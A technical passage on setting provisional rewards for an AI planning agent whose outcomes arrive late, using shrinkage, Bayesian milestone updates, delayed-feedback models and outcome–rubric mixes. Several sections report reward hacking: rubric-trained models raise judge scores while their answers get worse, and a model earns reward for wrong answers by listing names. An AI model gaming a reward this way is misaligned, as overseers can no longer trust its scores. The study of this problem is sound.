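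Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero and the winner's averages zero or more.

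In Smith and Winkler's example of equally good options with independent errors, the highest-scoring of three options is overestimated on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, the highest of four by 1.03 and the highest of ten by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, but by less than the original paper reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

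Their remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average of comparable options. In the simplest case:

adjusted estimate = average + [*t*² / (*t*² + *e*²)] × (estimate − average)

Here *t*² is the variance of the true values and *e*² is the variance of the errors. If half of the variance in the estimates is error, the formula keeps half of each option's distance from the average. If the assumptions about *t*, *e* and the average are right, the option with the highest adjusted estimate will, on average, be as good as that estimate.

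The fitted line already does this for the warehouse. The plan's score is 0.30 above average, but its prior is only 0.15 above average. The prior of 0.55 is based on plans with similar scores, including some that scored that high by luck, so picking the plan for its high score adds no further bias. The bias returns if the trainer has five judges score a plan and keeps the highest score, unless the past scores were chosen the same way.

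Shrinkage can also change which plan ranks first. A score from one quick judgement contains more error than an average of eight, so its slope should be smaller. With slopes of 0.3 and 0.5, a plan that scores 0.80 on a single judgement gets a prior of 0.49, while a plan that averages 0.70 over eight gets 0.50.

Too much shrinkage hides truly exceptional plans. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem in online experiments at Meta and warns that the result depends on the assumed average. In the longer 2026 version's simulations, applying one shrinkage rule to everything worked best when the assumptions were correct, but shrank too much when true effects were much larger than expected. Letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments was more robust. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends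 on the decision-maker's aim. A trainer needs sound values for the losing plans too, since they also count toward the group mean.

### Why training weakens the relation

Training selects high-scoring plans at every update, whereas a company picks a plan once, and this repeated selection makes the features of those plans more common. Some of those features reflect good planning, and others only raise the judge's score. Before training, a plan might score 0.80 mainly because its author understood the warehouse. After training, a plan might score 0.80 because it mentions everything the rubric usually asks for. The line fitted before training would still give both plans a prior of 0.55. An agent may also learn to exploit the timing of revisions, but the line becomes less accurate even if the trainer never revises a reward.

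*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a model's rubric score can rise while its answers get worse. After rubric training on medical questions, Qwen3-4B's score for covering the rubric's criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria that doctors wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An upward-sloping line fitted to the two scores before training would have predicted that the second score would rise too.

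The paper traces much of the problem to adding up criteria, which lets easy points make up for a serious omission. In a test on 300 medical cases, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The warehouse rubric has the same weakness, since a plan with no fallback can still score 0.80. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also lists failures that void a group, reached 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, still well below the untrained model. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference. In writing and dialogue, however, two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's work.

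Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of decay when the judge was weak. Besides the medical run described earlier, they trained a model on science questions, where the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. They sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36%, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, and in 35% it had credited something that the answer only implied or left out. The rest were loose matches, such as an answer on the right topic that never made the required point. These proportions barely changed during training or between judges, so a trainer could look for these errors from the start.

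Goel and colleagues found a version of this in research plans. As training went on, the model's own grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while a stronger grader rated them as less and less efficient. For a company with a fixed budget, that efficiency could decide whether a plan works.

All these comparisons use judges or written criteria instead of real outcomes, so they cannot show how fast the slope would fall for warehouse plans. They do show that a line fitted before training may not stay valid.

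### When to refit

Every new rubric or judge version needs a new line, because a score of 0.80 may no longer mean the same thing. Rescoring the stored plans with the new version avoids waiting for new outcomes.

The trainer should also refit when the policy's average score moves well away from the average in the fitted data. Suppose training raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.75 but the success rate stays at 40%. The old line would predict a success rate of 52.5%. If the refitted line has a slope of 0.3, the prior for a score of 0.80 falls from 0.55 to about 0.42.

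Plans with known outcomes can be used to check the prior directly. If 50 such plans had an average prior of 0.55, about 27 or 28 should succeed, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Nineteen successes would be more than two standard deviations below that, which would be a good reason to refit the prior.

This check arrives six months late and tests an old version of the policy. In the meantime, the trainer can have a stronger judge score a sample of current plans and have another judge, which isn't shown the rubric, compare them with older plans. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how much less probability the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the strong panel's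 scores peaked. With the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no such warning.

If these signs appear before new outcomes arrive, the trainer can temporarily lower the slope and widen the prior. The ledger should record which version of the line produced each prior, so that no one mistakes a change caused by refitting for new evidence about the plan.

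## Updating the estimate when partial outcomes arrive

At month one, the company reports that the warehouse plan has met its first milestone. Success still depends on the share of late deliveries at month six, so the milestone is only indirect evidence and settles none of the reward. Its weight depends on how much more often successful plans meet the milestone than failing plans do. Payoffs that settle in parts, such as savings booked every month, need a further step because each part permanently fixes some of the reward.

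### Updating the odds

The standard way to combine a prior with new evidence is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the plan's prior of 0.55 (the estimate from its rubric score) gives odds of 0.55 / 0.45 = 1.22. Each piece of news then multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of successful plans with this result / share of failed plans with this result)

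The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The estimate rises if this ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The chance of success is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

Suppose 80% of past successes and 40% of past failures met the month-one milestone. Among the plans that met it, 25% of successes and 60% of failures then missed the month-three target. The warehouse plan met the first and missed the second:

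| News | Successes with this result | Failures with this result | Ratio | Odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | – | – | – | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| Month-one milestone met | 80% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.44 | 0.71 |
| Month-three target missed | 25% | 60% | 0.42 | 1.02 | 0.50 |

If the plan had missed the first milestone, the ratio would have been 20% / 60% and the estimate would have dropped to 0.29. On day 0, the trainer expects 62% of such plans to meet the milestone, so the average of the two possible estimates is 0.62 × 0.71 + 0.38 × 0.29 = 0.55, the same as the day 0 estimate. Any sound update has this property, because if the trainer expected the estimate to rise on average, it should already be higher.

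Missing an easy milestone changes the estimate much more than meeting it does. If 98% of successes and 95% of failures meet the milestone, meeting it raises the estimate from 0.55 to 0.56, while missing it lowers the estimate to 0.33.

### Milestones that measure the same thing

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier outcomes, so the month-three rates above come from plans that had already met the first milestone.

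Suppose the company adds a check at month two, which 80% of all successes and 40% of all failures pass. A trainer who treats it as independent of the month-one milestone doubles the odds again, and the estimate rises from 0.71 to 0.83. But both checks may measure the same early burst of effort. If 95% of successes and 90% of failures that met the first milestone also pass the second check, the odds should rise by a factor of only 1.06, which brings the estimate to 0.72. If the trainer treated five such checks, including the milestone, as independent, the estimate would reach 0.98 even if the last four added no information. The policy would then receive nearly the full reward for a plan with about a 71% chance of success.

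The rubric score can overlap with a milestone too. If the judge gives credit for a detailed first month, high-scoring plans may meet the first milestone for reasons the prior already includes. The trainer can avoid counting the same evidence twice by taking the milestone rates from plans with similar scores, or by fitting one logistic regression to the score and all the milestones together. Logistic regression adds up evidence in log-odds and gives overlapping inputs smaller weights than they would get in separate regressions.

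Either approach needs a lot of completed plans. In a ledger with 40 successes and 60 failures, 32 successes and 24 failures would have met the first milestone. Of those, only 8 successes and about 14 failures would have then missed the target, and the month-three ratio would depend on these small counts. Even if the 0.71 were exact, a 95% range for the month-three estimate would run from about 0.34 to 0.67. With so little data, a trainer should pull the ratio towards 1, just as it shrinks a poorly measured slope.

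### A continuous outcome

Suppose the company instead measures the plan by the fraction of late deliveries it eliminates. On day 0 the trainer expects 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.20 describing how far results usually land from the estimate. At month two, a trial in one part of the warehouse eliminates 0.35 of late deliveries. The differences between past trials and final results also have a standard deviation of 0.20.

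If both errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and are independent, the update is a weighted average:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance of the reading)

new estimate = prior + weight × (reading − prior)

new variance = (1 − weight) × prior variance

The two variances are equal, so the trial's weight is 0.5. The estimate falls to 0.45 and its standard deviation to 0.14. If the trial's standard error were 0.40, its weight would be 0.2, and the estimate would fall only to 0.51.

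As before, treating overlapping evidence as independent gives it too much weight. Suppose a second trial also gives 0.35. If its error is independent of the first trial's, the estimate falls to 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.12. If both trials took place in the same unusually busy part of the warehouse and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the correct estimate is 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the second trial adds very little.

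One weakness of the Gaussian formula is that a reading reduces the standard deviation by the same amount whether it agrees with the prior or contradicts it. If a reading is very far from the prior, the trainer should check the assumed errors before trusting the smaller standard deviation.

### What silence means

Some plans can succeed on any day before the deadline but fail only when it passes. Consider a plan to win a new customer within six months, again with a prior of 0.55. The company hears at once if the customer signs, but a customer who has lost interest may never reply. Suppose the customer has not signed yet, and 60% of successful plans would have produced a signature by now. The other 40% and all failing plans would have produced no signature yet, so the odds of success fall from 1.22 to 0.49 and the estimate from 0.55 to 0.33.

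Online advertisers face this problem every day, because a purchase can follow a click by weeks. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) describes an early solution, in which a second model predicts the delay. A click without a purchase counts as a failure once the expected delay has passed, and drops out of the training data if it is too early to tell. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, use the calculation above in a general form:

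chance of success after silence = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + 1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the prior and *s* is the share of successes that would not have arrived yet. At the deadline *s* reaches zero, so the estimate does too.

The 60% in the example is realistic for advertising. Liu, Ao and colleagues report in *Online Conversion Rate Prediction via Multi-Interval Screening and Synthesizing under Delayed Feedback* that about 60% of conversions, such as purchases, in a widely used dataset from the advertising company Criteo happen within a day of the click, and the slowest take up to 30 days. A model that treated every click that hadn't led to a conversion after one day as a failure would mislabel about 40% of the eventual conversions.

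The delay pattern matters as much as the formula. Earlier models often assumed an exponential distribution, under which a success that is still to come is equally likely to arrive on any given day. Yoshikawa and Imai point out that real delays are often periodic and vary from case to case, so their model lets the daily rate rise and fall over time and depend on the ad and the user. Many of the clicks in their training data have not yet led to a purchase. The method therefore alternates between estimating the chance that each of these clicks will still lead to one and using those chances to refit the models of purchases and delays. On real advertising data, it predicted purchases better than the exponential version.

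Using a single delay pattern for all plans would penalise slow strategies. If only 20% of successful plans of a slower kind would have produced a signature by now, the lack of one should lower their estimate from 0.55 to 0.49. A trainer who used the 60% figure would lower it to 0.33.

Silence is weaker evidence of failure if failures also become known early. If 30% of failing plans would have received a clear refusal by now, the estimate falls to 0.41 instead of 0.33, and if refusals arrived as fast as signatures, silence would not change the estimate. The warehouse's final outcome is measured on a fixed date, so its absence before month six is not evidence. An overdue milestone report, however, is evidence of failure. If 10% of successful plans and 30% of failing ones report late, a late report should lower an estimate of 0.71 to 0.45 until the figures arrive.

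### When the company does not follow the plan

Whether a milestone is met depends on both the plan and its execution, but the policy wrote only the plan. The trainer therefore needs to estimate the chance that the warehouse will reach its target separately from the chance that the plan would have worked if the company had followed it. The reward should track the second estimate. As long as the company follows the plan, the same evidence applies to both.

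Suppose the plan depends on extra collections by the carrier and the company never orders them. Almost any warehouse would then miss the month-three target, whether its plan was good or bad. If 85% of good plans and 90% of bad ones would miss it, the ratio is 0.94, and a miss lowers the estimate for the plan only from 0.71 to 0.70. The forecast for the warehouse may fall much further.

In the warehouse ledger, the extra collections started three weeks late. A delay like that could make 55% of good plans and 75% of bad ones miss the target, which would put the estimate at 0.64 instead of 0.50. The right figure depends on the past plans used to set the usual miss rates of 25% for good plans and 60% for bad ones. The ledger's 0.50 is based on the assumption that most of those plans also ran a few weeks late. If so, the rates already include the effect of such delays, and adjusting for this one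 would count it twice.

Sometimes a company departs from a plan because the plan was flawed. If it abandons a schedule that nobody could have kept, the departure is evidence about the plan. The ledger should therefore record whether a departure came from a flaw in the plan or from an unrelated event. Someone should make that judgement before the milestone result is known, because people look harder for excuses after a failure than after a success. The same discount applies to successes. If the company replaces the plan's main measure with its own and then reaches the target, the success is weak evidence for the agent's advice.

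A trainer could reduce the problem by asking companies in advance to limit departures from the plan, as Si and colleagues did with their researchers, though a company with late deliveries has good reasons to improvise.

### Impatient Bandits: learning from early listening

The audio streaming company Spotify uses partial outcomes to decide which new podcasts to recommend. It wants to find shows that people keep listening to, so it measures a recommendation by the number of days on which a user listens to the show over about two months. Complete results for a new show are therefore unavailable until about two months after its release. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed a way to estimate the result from the days observed so far. A bandit is a problem of repeated choice in which the chooser learns only about the options it tries. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald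 and colleagues (2025) added a theoretical analysis and a live test in *Impatient Bandits*, a longer paper on the 2023 method.

The method's core is a Gaussian filter, which extends the weighted average above from one number to a whole series:

1. Complete records of past shows supply the average listening on each day, how much shows differ, and how listening on one day relates to listening on another. They also show how much individual users differ from the average for their show.
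2. A new show starts with the average pattern of past shows as its prior.
3. As each day's data arrives, the filter compares it with the expected listening and revises the estimates for all the days, including those still to come.
4. Adding up the daily estimates gives the show's expected reward and its uncertainty.

For one user with some days observed, the third step is:

**μ**′ = **μ** + **Σ**(all, seen) × [**Σ**(seen, seen) + **V**(seen, seen)]⁻¹ × (**z** − **μ**(seen))

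Here **μ** is the expected listening on each day, and **z** is the user's actual listening on the days seen so far. **Σ** describes how shows vary around the average pattern, and **V** describes how users vary around their show's pattern. The expression before the last bracket replaces the single weight in the earlier formula. If shows with a strong first week usually have a strong eighth week, the update uses that correlation through **Σ**. The corresponding update for the uncertainty must reduce it, so the plus sign in the 2023 paper's formula for that update should be a minus.

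The filter also handles overlapping evidence. A user who listened on Monday is more likely to listen on Tuesday, so the two days are not independent. Zhang and colleagues transform each day's result to remove the noise predictable from earlier days, which lets them add one day at a time without counting the same evidence twice. The same method would work for a series of correlated warehouse readings.

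The method chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws one random value from each show's current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with a slightly lower but very uncertain estimate will sometimes win, so the system keeps learning about it. The randomness also helps when outcomes are delayed, because a rule that always picked the highest estimate would repeat the same choice until new data changed it.

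#### How much early evidence is worth

Zhang and colleagues define the value of progressive feedback as the information that partial results add about a show's true average reward, beyond what complete results provide. Their theorem bounds the regret, meaning the reward lost by not always choosing the best show. Using partial results instead of waiting for complete ones multiplies this bound by exp(−value), apart from a small rounding term. A value of zero leaves the bound unchanged, and a value of 0.69 halves it.

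In the Gaussian case, exp(−value) is the standard deviation with the partial results divided by the standard deviation without them. The warehouse trial cut the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.14, so its value is about 0.35. A trainer could use this measure to compare possible milestones before asking a company to collect them. The theorem assumes that outcomes are Gaussian and the prior is correct.

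McDonald and colleagues fitted the prior on 200 shows and tested it on 200 later ones, using 8.77 million user records in total. In simulations based on these records, both papers compared the filter with three alternatives. The first waited for complete results, the second used only whether the user came back the day after discovering the show, and the third was an unrealistic ideal that had all 60 days of data at once. The filter came close to the ideal. The next-day measure did about as well as the filter for the first month, but then stopped improving because it favoured the wrong shows.

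When Zhang and colleagues replaced the prior fitted to past data with an uninformative one, the filter did about as badly as waiting for complete results. In another simulation, they kept 60 shows available and replaced the oldest one every day. Waiting was nearly useless because each show left at about the time its first complete results arrived. The filter had less than half the cumulative regret of either waiting or using the next-day measure. A policy in training resembles this second simulation because it keeps changing while its old plans are still unresolved.

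#### The live test

The live test reordered podcasts on one shelf of Spotify's home page for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked each show by the chance that a user would try it, multiplied by the number of days the user would then be expected to listen. The control version estimated those days only from users who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a default value. The test version used the filter to include recent listening. In the results, an impression is one appearance of a recommendation on a user's screen.

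| Change per impression, compared with control | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Users trying a new show | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

Impressions barely changed (+2.15% for recent shows and −0.02% overall), so the gains came from recommending better shows to the right people. Six months later, Zhang and colleagues could see which of the recent shows had held their listeners. The test version had moved impressions away from the weaker half and towards the strongest shows. Spotify ran further tests and then adopted the method for all users.

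This test is strong evidence that partial outcomes can improve decisions before the final ones arrive. It doesn't support Thompson sampling, because the test version always ranked shows by their average estimate, without deliberately exploring. The test also didn't train a policy on revised rewards. The filter changed which existing shows people saw, whereas a revised plan reward changes how a model writes its next plan.

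### One plan is more like a listener than a show

A podcast reaches thousands of people, while a company usually carries out a plan once. In McDonald and colleagues' data, eight days of listening explained 50% of the variation in average reward for a show with a very large number of users, and a month explained 95%. For a single user, about ten days explained just over half. The single-user figure is the better guide to a one-off plan, but it may be optimistic because it comes from a setting where people form regular habits.

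In the warehouse trial, one reading of 0.35 with an error of 0.20 moved the estimate from 0.55 to 0.45. An average of 0.35 over 100 independent trials would have an error of 0.02 and would move the estimate to 0.35. A chain that used the same plan in many warehouses could bring the error closer to 0.02, though its trials would not be fully independent.

Having many users also makes the Gaussian assumption safer. Whether a user listens on a given day is a yes-or-no outcome, which a normal distribution describes badly, but McDonald and colleagues argue that this does little harm because averages over many users are close to normal. One plan with two yes-or-no milestones has no such average, so the odds form suits it better.

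The amount of past data limits how detailed the model can be. A table of how 60 days vary together has 1,830 separate entries, which is reasonable with millions of listening records but far too many for 100 plans. Two milestones and a final outcome need only six. The trainer should start with a few milestones clearly connected to the result, and add more only if they improve predictions for plans not used to fit the model.

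We can still use completed cases to fit the relation between early and late results, and we can still track the uncertainty. If a company agrees, Thompson sampling could also help choose which of several plans the company tries. But Thompson sampling should not set the reward, because a random draw would add noise to training without adding information about the plan.

### Learning the update from successive estimates

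The methods so far need explicit rates or variances for every kind of news. A model can instead learn to estimate the chance of success directly from a plan's current situation. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, showed that correcting each estimate towards the next one can work better than waiting for the final outcome and correcting all the estimates towards that.

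Sutton's example is a forecaster who predicts Saturday's weather every day of the week. If the forecast is a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises its predictions for days like Monday straight away, without waiting for Saturday. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new estimate for a stage = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

At the last stage, the actual outcome takes the place of the next estimate.

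The warehouse plan's estimate was 0.71 after month one and 0.50 after month three, and the plan eventually succeeded. With a step size of 0.1, the temporal-difference rule lowers the estimate from 0.71 to 0.69 for plans that have just met their first milestone. Learning from the final outcome would instead raise it to 0.74. This second correction uses the plan's actual result, which includes the effect of any luck after month three.

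Over many plans, the two rules should settle on the same value if the later estimates are right, but the temporal-difference rule does so with less noise. After month three, a plan that met its first milestone has an estimate of 0.50 if it missed the second target and 0.82 if it met it. These estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.15 around a mean of 0.71, whereas final outcomes of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the month-three estimates are correct, learning from them takes about a ninth as many plans as learning from final outcomes to reach the same precision.

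Sutton tested the idea on a simple random walk. A marker starts in the middle of seven positions and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end, and the learner predicts the chance that it will finish on the right. A parameter, λ, controls how far each change in the prediction spreads back to earlier ones. At λ = 1 the method is equivalent to learning from final outcomes, and at λ = 0 it corrects only the most recent prediction. Sutton averaged the results over 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner could go over the same walks repeatedly, λ = 0 gave the smallest errors and λ = 1 the largest. With a single pass, the best λ was about 0.3, because at λ = 0 information about the outcome moves back only one step at a time.

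A trainer with a ledger can avoid that slowness. Sutton notes that a learner with stored data can work backwards, correcting the last estimate first and then moving each earlier one towards the corrected estimate that follows it. A single pass then carries a final result back to day 0.

The method can fail if the description of a stage leaves out something important. Sutton imagines a game position that usually leads to defeat, but always leads to victory when it follows a particular position. A learner that looks only at the current position would wrongly mark down the earlier one. For a warehouse, "missed the month-three target" could similarly group plans that started late with plans that didn't work. The description should therefore include departures and earlier milestones, though every added detail leaves fewer past plans in each group.

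Estimates can agree with one another and all be wrong. Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s adjusted its evaluation of each position towards that of the next, but never tied the final position to the result of the game. As Sutton points out, a program that gave every position the same value would have satisfied this rule perfectly, and Samuel found that his program sometimes got worse with practice. The trainer has a similar problem during the first six months of a new planning project, when there are no final outcomes. Temporal-difference learning can use the results of completed plans to improve estimates for unfinished ones, but only once some plans have finished.

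Developers already use the method to train models that score reasoning. *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for mathematics by moving its score for each reasoning step towards a target based on later steps, with the last step tied to the final result. The average gap between a step's score and its target was 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a conventional reward model. Using the new scores to choose the best of many answers improved results by up to 6.6%. When the researchers combined the scores with a check of the final answer, training on 2,500 examples matched other methods trained on 50,100. Finished examples are quick to produce in mathematics, but each new warehouse plan takes six months to supply one.

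## Deciding how much weight the rubric keeps

When the warehouse plan reaches its target at month six, the ledger changes the plan's reward to 1 and the rubric score no longer counts. A trainer could reasonably keep some weight on the rubric instead. The plan had only an even chance at month three, so its success was partly luck, yet it gets the same reward as a plan that was certain to work. Whether the rubric should still count depends on what the reward is meant to measure.

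### The result or the decision

If the reward is meant to measure the plan's result, the final outcome replaces the rubric. The company wants fewer late deliveries, and it used the rubric only as a substitute until it could count them. If the reward is meant to measure the quality of the decision, given what the agent could have known at the time, one outcome is weak evidence, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and a bad plan can succeed through good luck. The rubric therefore keeps some weight after the outcome is known.

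If the estimates are right, the two targets agree on average. A plan with a true 55% chance of success gets a reward of 0.55 every time under the decision target. Under the result target, its reward is 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, which has the same average but is much noisier.

Averaging over many plans reduces the effect of luck on the outcomes but doesn't correct a rubric's mistakes. The average of 25 outcomes has a standard error of about 0.10. If the rubric overrates some type of plan by 0.10, its error is smaller than the noise in the outcomes until the trainer has about 25 results for that type, and larger afterwards. This persistent error and the policy's tendency to learn what the judge scores highly are the main reasons to give weight to the outcomes.

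The main argument for keeping weight on the rubric is that outcomes can hide bad reasoning. Chai and colleagues checked 150 forecasting runs on 30 live questions for errors such as overstated evidence. The runs with errors picked the right outcome about as often as the runs without. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes cannot reveal a flawed process. The errors they looked for may instead have little effect on accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell.

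Judging the process has its own weakness. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that a coherent record of an agent's reasoning may not be faithful, because the conclusion may not follow from the earlier steps. They add that this is particularly hard to detect in forecasting, where nobody knows the outcome yet.

Some criteria should continue to apply under either target because the outcome doesn't measure them. A plan could reach the delivery target by overspending or by cutting drivers' rest breaks, and the share of late orders would not show it. A trainer should treat such criteria as conditions on the reward, since they still matter however many deliveries succeed.

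### Fixed mixes and schedules

Most published schemes for combining rubrics with outcomes come from tasks where a program or a judge can check the answer immediately. They test how much credit good work should earn relative to a correct answer, but offer little guidance for when the outcome is delayed.

The simplest scheme is a fixed mix:

reward = *a* × outcome + (1 − *a*) × rubric score

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed mix of outcome and rubric rewards to train a model that answers questions about images. The rubrics check whether the answer matches the image, follows from the evidence and obeys the instructions. The model improved more than a version trained on correct answers alone. A veto cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric if the model makes a listed serious error. A warehouse trainer could use a similar veto to enforce budgets and rest breaks.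 *RuCL* (2026) also keeps the mix fixed, but gives the harder criteria more weight as training goes on.

Other methods change the mix by the calendar. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Atom-Searcher*, trained a research agent with a score for its reasoning steps, whose weight falls in a straight line:

weight of the process score = 0.5 × (1 − current step / total steps)

They reason that a weak model rarely gets the whole answer right but often takes some useful steps, which an outcome reward would punish along with the wrong answer. Later in training, good steps and right answers usually go together, and the process score mostly adds noise. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists two methods that follow a similar order. One, SRL, first rewards steps that resemble an expert's and then switches to rewarding correct final answers.

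*From Sufficiency to Reflection* (He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan, 2025) compared several schedules on questions that require more than one search. The paper's own schedule keeps the process scores at nearly full weight for most of training, then removes them within a few dozen steps around the 90% mark. It came first or second on all four datasets. A straight-line decline did worst, with exact-match accuracy 2.35 points lower on average, and fixed weights fell in between. Deng and colleagues used different process scores and models, so this doesn't show that their schedule was a mistake, but it does show that the shape of the decline matters. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) does the opposite, keeping the process reward for correct solutions small when most attempts at a problem fail and raising it as the model gets better at the problem.

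None of these schedules fits the warehouse, because they set the weight by how long the model has trained rather than by the evidence about each plan. A plan written in the last week of training has no outcome yet, so a schedule that had reached zero would leave it without a reward for six months. Early in training, the reward for a plan with a dozen results would still depend heavily on its rubric score. Training does weaken the link between scores and results, which is a good reason to trust the rubric less over time, but refitting the prior corrects for that directly.

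### Gates that switch the rubric on and off

A gate makes the rubric's weight depend on the outcome. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, trained models to answer questions by linking facts scattered across very long texts. An outcome reward can credit an answer that is right by accident. In one of their examples, the model gave the correct nationality after confusing one song with another. Their rubric therefore measures how many of the people, places and works along the correct chain of reasoning appear in the response. Only correct answers receive rubric credit:

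reward for a correct answer = 0.7 + 0.3 × rubric score

reward for a wrong answer = 0

The rubric score in this formula is relative to the best response in the group. The table shows the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model on five tests.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 53.3 |
| Correct answers only | 53.7 |
| Fixed mix for all answers | 57.1 |
| Rubric credit for correct answers only | 59.0 |

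Under the fixed mix, a model can earn reward for a wrong answer by listing names from the text. The model trained with the fixed mix finished with a higher combined reward than the gated model, even though its answers were less often correct and covered less of the reasoning chain. The gated model scored about five points higher on two of the tests but 1.4 points lower on another.

The rubric's share of the reward mattered about as much as the gate. Cutting that share from 0.3 to 0.1 gave an average of 58.3, and raising it to 0.5 gave 57.1. With models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, the full method beat training on correct answers alone by only 0.9 and 1.4 points. Lin and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so differences of this size are uncertain.

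*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. When some attempts at a mathematics problem are right and others wrong, only correctness counts. When all of them are wrong, correctness gives GRPO nothing to compare, so the method uses a separate model's scores for the individual reasoning steps instead. Before training, the paper's smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set.

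They tested the gate on two forms of process reward, one that combines the step scores into a single number and one that gives each step its own credit. The averages below are for the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model over six mathematics tests.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 24.8% |
| Single process score, no gate | 10.0% |
| Single process score, with gate | 26.7% |
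| Step-by-step credit, no gate | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step credit, with gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate helped in both cases, and without it the process scores did more harm than good. The gain over ordinary outcome training is less certain. Most of it comes from one test, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. A modified version of GRPO that used no process scores also averaged 26.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0% when only correct answers were rewarded.

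In this table, the runs without a gate used only process scores, so they do not test a fixed mix of process and outcome rewards. Agrawal and colleagues tested one separately by adding the reward for a correct answer to every step's score, at weights from 0 to 1. Raising the weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

Both gates depend on a check that is almost always right, as it is in mathematics. A good warehouse plan, however, can fail through bad luck. Lin and colleagues' rule would give that plan no reward, and it would leave every plan without one until month six. VeriGate's rule suits a provisional reward better because it uses process scores when outcomes cannot separate the attempts. But when only one of four plans is carried out, outcomes can never rank the whole group, so the trainer needs to vary the weight of the process scores gradually instead of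 switching them on or off. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a similar extension, in which the strength of the process reward depends on the outcome check's confidence.

### Setting the weight by the evidence

The amount of evidence can set the weight directly. Suppose a chain uses the same plan at several of its warehouses, and each one either reaches its target or misses it. The plan has some underlying success rate *q*, which nobody knows. Its rubric score gives a prior *m* of 0.55, and a second number, *k*, describes how firmly the trainer should hold to it. The Beta-binomial model expresses this prior as a Beta distribution, in which the plausibility of each value of *q* is proportional to:

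*q*^(*km* − 1) × (1 − *q*)^(*k*(1 − *m*) − 1)

If *s* of the first *n* warehouses succeed, the probability of that result is proportional to *q*^*s* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *s*). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, which gives another Beta distribution. Its mean is the new estimate:

new estimate = (*km* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*)

The same formula can be written as a weighted average:

new estimate = [*k* / (*k* + *n*)] × prior + [*n* / (*k* + *n*)] × observed success rate

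The rubric's weight is therefore *k* / (*k* + *n*). With *k* = 6, the rubric counts as much as six earlier results, including 3.3 successes.

| Results so far | Rubric's weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| One success in one | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| No success in one | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| One success in two | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| No success in two | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Nine successes in eighteen | 0.25 | 0.51 |

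One success in two and nine in eighteen are the same success rate, but the larger sample pulls the estimate further towards 0.50.

The table also shows that the choice of target can change which plans training encourages. The other three plans in the warehouse group have priors of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40. If the chosen plan fails and its reward becomes 0, the group mean is about 0.31, so training discourages the chosen plan and encourages the three untried ones. If its reward falls only to 0.47, it stays above the group mean of 0.43 and training still encourages it. A second failure would lower it to 0.41, just below the new group mean of about 0.42.

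#### Where *k* comes from

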